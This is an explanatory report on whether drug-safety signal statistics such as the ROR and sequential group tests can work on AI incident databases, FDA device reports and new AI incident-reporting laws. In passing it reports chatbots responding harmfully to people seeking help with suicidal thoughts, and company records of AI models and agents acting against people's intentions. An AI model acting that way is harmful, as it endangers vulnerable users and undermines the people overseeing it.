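The researchers replayed VAERS reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and used government figures to estimate each group's share of vaccinated people. With α = 0.1 and β = 2, the tests flagged young men first. The table gives the date of each flag in 2021 and the total number of myocarditis reports received by then.

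| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |
| Betting | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |
| Finite-sample | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |

Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected group, so the first flags were correct and may have come before the actual discovery. The dates for boys are later partly because the US didn't authorise vaccination at ages 12 to 15 until May.

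However, the analysts already knew to look at myocarditis. They suggest that doctors' case studies from early 2021 could have raised the suspicion at the time. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the test could find the people most affected by a suspected reaction, not how quickly it could discover the reaction. Disproportionality analysis, by contrast, can screen every reaction in the database.

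The order of the reports also affects how soon a test flags a group. The researchers shuffled the reports 100 times. By the hundredth report, the asymptotic test had flagged a group in every shuffle, the betting test in around 80 and the finite-sample test in about 20. The experiment also didn't compare vaccinated with unvaccinated people. If young men had more myocarditis than other groups regardless of vaccination, the tests could flag them for that reason alone.

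A second experiment, on mortgages, came closer to the intended use, but its reports were simulated. It covered 115 groups and used data on about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest US lenders in 2019. The harm was being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income. In one simulation, applicants in better financial health were more likely to complain. In that simulation, the betting test needed 638 reports on average at β = 1.2, and the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.70. At β = 1.8, the test needed more than 16,000 reports.

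The results were worse when applicants in poorer financial health complained more. At β = 1.6, the asymptotic test flagged groups with an average relative risk of 1.05, so they were hardly worse off than anyone else. The most extreme group in that simulation over-reported by a factor of 2.7, so the guaranteed minimum would have been 1.6/2.7, or about 0.6, which is too low to indicate discrimination.

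### How the test differs from the PRR and ROR

Dai, Gradu and colleagues borrow the idea of a reporting system and add statistics, but they never mention disproportionality analysis, the PRR or the ROR. Their test compares groups of people within one system, whereas the PRR and ROR compare products. The test also requires each group's share of users, which the PRR and ROR don't require. A bank could work out these shares for its loan applicants, but an outsider studying a chatbot would probably need the company's help.

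Selective reporting also affects the two approaches differently. A general readiness to report cancels out of the ROR. In the sequential test, however, a group that complains more readily about everything gains a larger share of the reports, so the administrator has to assume a value for b. The sequential test also misses a system that harms every group equally, much as the ROR misses a product that raises every harm equally.

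Dai, Gradu and colleagues also suggest comparing batches of a medicine, rather than demographic groups, to find a batch with a manufacturing fault. The same calculation could compare versions of an AI model if the developer disclosed how much people used each one.

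## Would the ratios work on today's AI incident databases?

Anyone can calculate the ratios from today's AI incident databases, but the results would often be misleading. The databases contain few entries for any one pair of system and harm, and many entries do not name a product. Some pairs also get more news coverage than others, which the ratios cannot correct for. No published study appears to have calculated a PRR, ROR, IC or EBGM from AI incidents. None appears to have done so for AI-enabled medical devices either, even though the FDA's reports on them are much closer to drug data.

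### AI devices in the FDA's reports

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 such reports on AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 of them: a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app (275).

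The published counts are enough for a rough trial of the method. An injury is recorded in 42 of the glucose monitor's 275 reports and in 42 of the 668 reports on all other AI devices. The ROR is (42 × 626)/(233 × 42), or 2.7, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 4.2, which is high enough to flag the pair. But nearly half of the comparison reports (319) are about the microbe system. Most of these describe a misidentified microbe, which counts as a malfunction, and only 3 record an injury. Without that product, the ROR is 1.4, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.3, so the apparent signal came largely from the make-up of the comparison group.

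It is also unclear how many of these reports concern the AI itself. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices and found that the AI might have contributed to the event in 108 of them, while another 148 contained too little information to tell. Babic and colleagues found no event date in 32% of the reports they studied, and neither of the two reports filed as deaths included any reason to blame the device.

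The closest statistical study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), takes a different approach. It followed 903 devices and estimated which features and reported problems were associated with earlier recall. Devices with reported problems in how people used them were recalled at about 3.3 times the rate of other devices, although the 95% interval, from 0.97 to 10.71, just includes no difference. The study found no problem reports or manufacturers' safety notices for 826 of the devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* similarly found reports on only 36 of 691 devices.

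### How events enter the AI databases

For AI outside medicine, the main sources are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Volunteers send news articles, court filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group those about the same event into one incident. According to Abraham and colleagues, it held 1,200 incidents supported by 5,300 documents in October 2025. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents by spring 2026. In September the database's home page showed incident ID 1697 and document ID 7977, but the totals may be lower than these ID numbers.

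The OECD's monitor is larger and mostly automatic. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the groups that describe an AI incident or a hazard, which is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In November 2026 the OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

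The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts this coverage into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share over time. Like the PRR, this analysis uses shares, but it compares a theme with its own past rather than one product with others. A theme's share can fall just because journalists are writing more about other themes.

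### How the entries compare with drug reports

Drug databases are much larger than AI incident databases. *Adverse drug events associated with tiotropium*, a study of an inhaled lung medicine, found 23,258 FDA reports that the drug had been taken by the wrong route, more than the total number of entries in the OECD's monitor for all AI systems. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* used a threshold of more than 100 reports per drug-event pair, which would rule out nearly every pair in the AI Incident Database.

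A drug report must name a suspect medicine, but an AI incident often has no identifiable product. In MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which classifies the AI Incident Database's entries, the most common type of system is one that generates deepfake videos. Victims and journalists rarely know which software made a fake. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added from May to July 2026, and most titles in its group on scams name no AI tool. Analysts cannot form a system-harm pair from these entries unless they treat all deepfake software as one product.

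Versions are often missing too. Of the 11 entries in the roundup's group on chatbots and personal harm, at least seven have titles that mention ChatGPT without specifying the model, and one names GPT-4o. An analyst who pooled all versions of ChatGPT could miss a fault that a single update introduced. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with self-driving cars, where reports of separate accidents often lack the technical details to tell them apart.

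Drug regulators also have a much finer vocabulary for harm. MedDRA arranges specific reactions in a hierarchy, so analysts can combine related terms when reports are scarce. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (2025) also lets the IC for one reaction draw on data about reactions with similar meanings. By contrast, MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels of severity. A category as broad as physical harm could cover both a robotaxi collision and an injury caused by a chatbot's medical advice, so investigators would learn nothing new from a high ratio for robotaxis and physical harm.

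A language model assigns these categories, which makes it practical to code the whole database. As of 2024, human annotators had applied one of the main harm taxonomies to only 214 of more than 750 incidents. Paeth and colleagues report that annotators still disagreed after repeated revisions of the instructions. MIT says the model's labels match expert consensus about as well as two experts' labels match each other, but warns that some errors remain and that patterns in the data need further checks.

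Duplicates are a serious problem in the OECD's monitor. The software processes news in four-day windows, so it may record a later article about the same event as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

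The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but one entry may cover many victims. For example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, is a single entry.

Finally, few of the people who submit entries suffered the harm themselves. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors supplied 4,932. Most contributors submit an article they happened to read. Sudden, dramatic events reported in English are therefore likely to be recorded, while a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't be.

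Editors influence the counts as well. At least 15 of the 148 entries in the mid-2026 roundup concern Kosovo. Atherton explains that fake election videos there prompted a search back through local coverage. The search added events the international press had missed, but it also made Kosovo look like a centre of AI-generated political fakes.

### What duplicates do to a small table

Take an invented database of 1,200 incidents. Sixty name a particular chatbot, 40 name financial fraud, and 6 name both.

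| | Names fraud | Does not name fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Names the chatbot | 6 | 54 |
| Names other systems | 34 | 1,106 |

The ROR is (6 × 1,106)/(54 × 34), or 3.6, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 9.0. The PRR is 3.4, and both pass their usual thresholds. Six incidents name both the chatbot and fraud, three times the expected 60 × 40/1,200 = 2, but the IC narrowly fails because its lower limit is about −0.04. With so few incidents, whether the pair is flagged to an investigator depends on which measure the analyst chose.

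Now suppose that four of the six entries describe the same fraud, which newspapers covered again when the victim sued and when the case reached court. Removing the three duplicates leaves three incidents in the top-left cell. The ROR falls to 1.8, and its interval widens to 0.5 to 6.1. The PRR also drops below its threshold of 2. Removing just two duplicates would have brought the lower limit of the ROR below 1.

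Shrinkage would make the first result less extreme, but it does not show that four entries describe one event. An analyst has to read the entries to find that out, and should always do so before passing on a flagged pair, since reading six entries takes a few minutes.

### News reports against collision records

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check news-based data against official records. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the overlap as 85 months, although these dates span 74.)

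The database had at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the official record had up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (r = 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, at a two-month delay, and this was not statistically significant.

The researchers also used each series to assign every month to one of their phases, such as rapid expansion. The two sets of labels matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's κ was 0.062, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

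These results are a strong reason not to trust trends in the number of news-based incidents. They do not test disproportionality, which concerns how harms are distributed among products. A database could miss most collisions and still correctly show that one company's cars hit cyclists unusually often, provided that journalists missed all kinds of collision at similar rates for every company. Small monthly counts would also weaken the correlation, even if journalists chose collisions at random. A direct test would calculate the ROR for each pair of company and collision type in both sources and check whether the same pairs stood out.

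### Twelve entries, up to 110,025 conversations

Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm shows that a count of incidents may be a poor measure of the amount of harm. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that the 2024 entries represented two conversations and the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025.

Six of the 12 entries described individual people, and three described safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies. The other three were broader accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Two of these three produced nearly all of the estimated total, but in a two-by-two table each would count the same as an entry about one person.

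The researchers then estimated harm and use separately from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and how often its models handled difficult test conversations badly. Assuming that other chatbots had similar rates, the researchers arrived at these totals for the US:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
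| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded harmfully | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

So database entries rose sixfold, harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, and the risk per conversation fell by almost half. These estimates are rough because they apply one company's figures to the whole industry. The researchers concluded that use was growing while harm per use was falling, but their own model gave that conclusion a probability of only 59%. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for harm to have grown as fast as the number of entries.

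### Is the lack of usage data the main obstacle?

Missing usage data is a weak objection to the ROR, because exposure cancels in the ratio. Critics of AI incident counts often point out that nobody outside the companies knows how much people use each system, and this is a strong reason not to treat the counts as rates.

Selective news coverage is a bigger problem. If journalists are especially likely to cover suicides linked to one chatbot, the extra stories inflate the ROR for that chatbot and suicide.

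Drug reports also suffer from notoriety bias, but many come from doctors and patients who weren't prompted by publicity. Almost every AI incident enters the database because someone thought it was worth publishing. Analysts can also calculate a drug pair's score using only reports from before the first headline, but an AI pair usually has no reports that early.

The sequential test for over-represented groups suggests another objection, because Dai and colleagues designed it for reports on a single system with a known population of users. News events about many systems have no such population. They show that a system can fail in a certain way, but they show little about how it usually behaves.

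As long as nobody publishes the ratios as safety rankings, a weak signal may still be worth checking, since a false alarm might take an investigator only an afternoon. But the AI Incident Database added only about 11 entries a week in mid-2026, and one person could read them all without a statistical filter. The OECD's monitor is big enough for a filter to save time, but someone would first have to remove its duplicates.

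### Could new laws produce better data?

Reports that companies must file by law would depend less on journalists and should identify the system involved. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require such reports.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
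| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | 2 August 2026 in the Act as passed |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier AI developers | Much the same as in California | January 2027 |

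In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring, credit and education. The duty to report on these systems is the most promising for disproportionality analysis because it covers many different products. The California and New York laws would give an analyst only a few companies to compare and a short list of extreme events.

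Outside researchers may see little of this data. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state requires public disclosure and that the EU's authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports. Unless the national authorities choose to pool their reports, each could have too few for the ratios to work. The Act's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

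Companies may already hold far more data than the public databases. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting cases in which its models act against people's intentions, and disclosed six more incidents. Later that month, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and others had recorded at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Records on this scale could be enough for the ratios to work if companies classified incidents in the same way.

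McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, doubts that companies will share such records willingly. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues that a frank written account of a failure can become evidence in a lawsuit, so the organisations that best understand their failures have the most reason not to document them. McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, where companies and officials have long experience of sharing information. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define types of AI incident and create a route towards federal reporting, beginning with voluntary reports.
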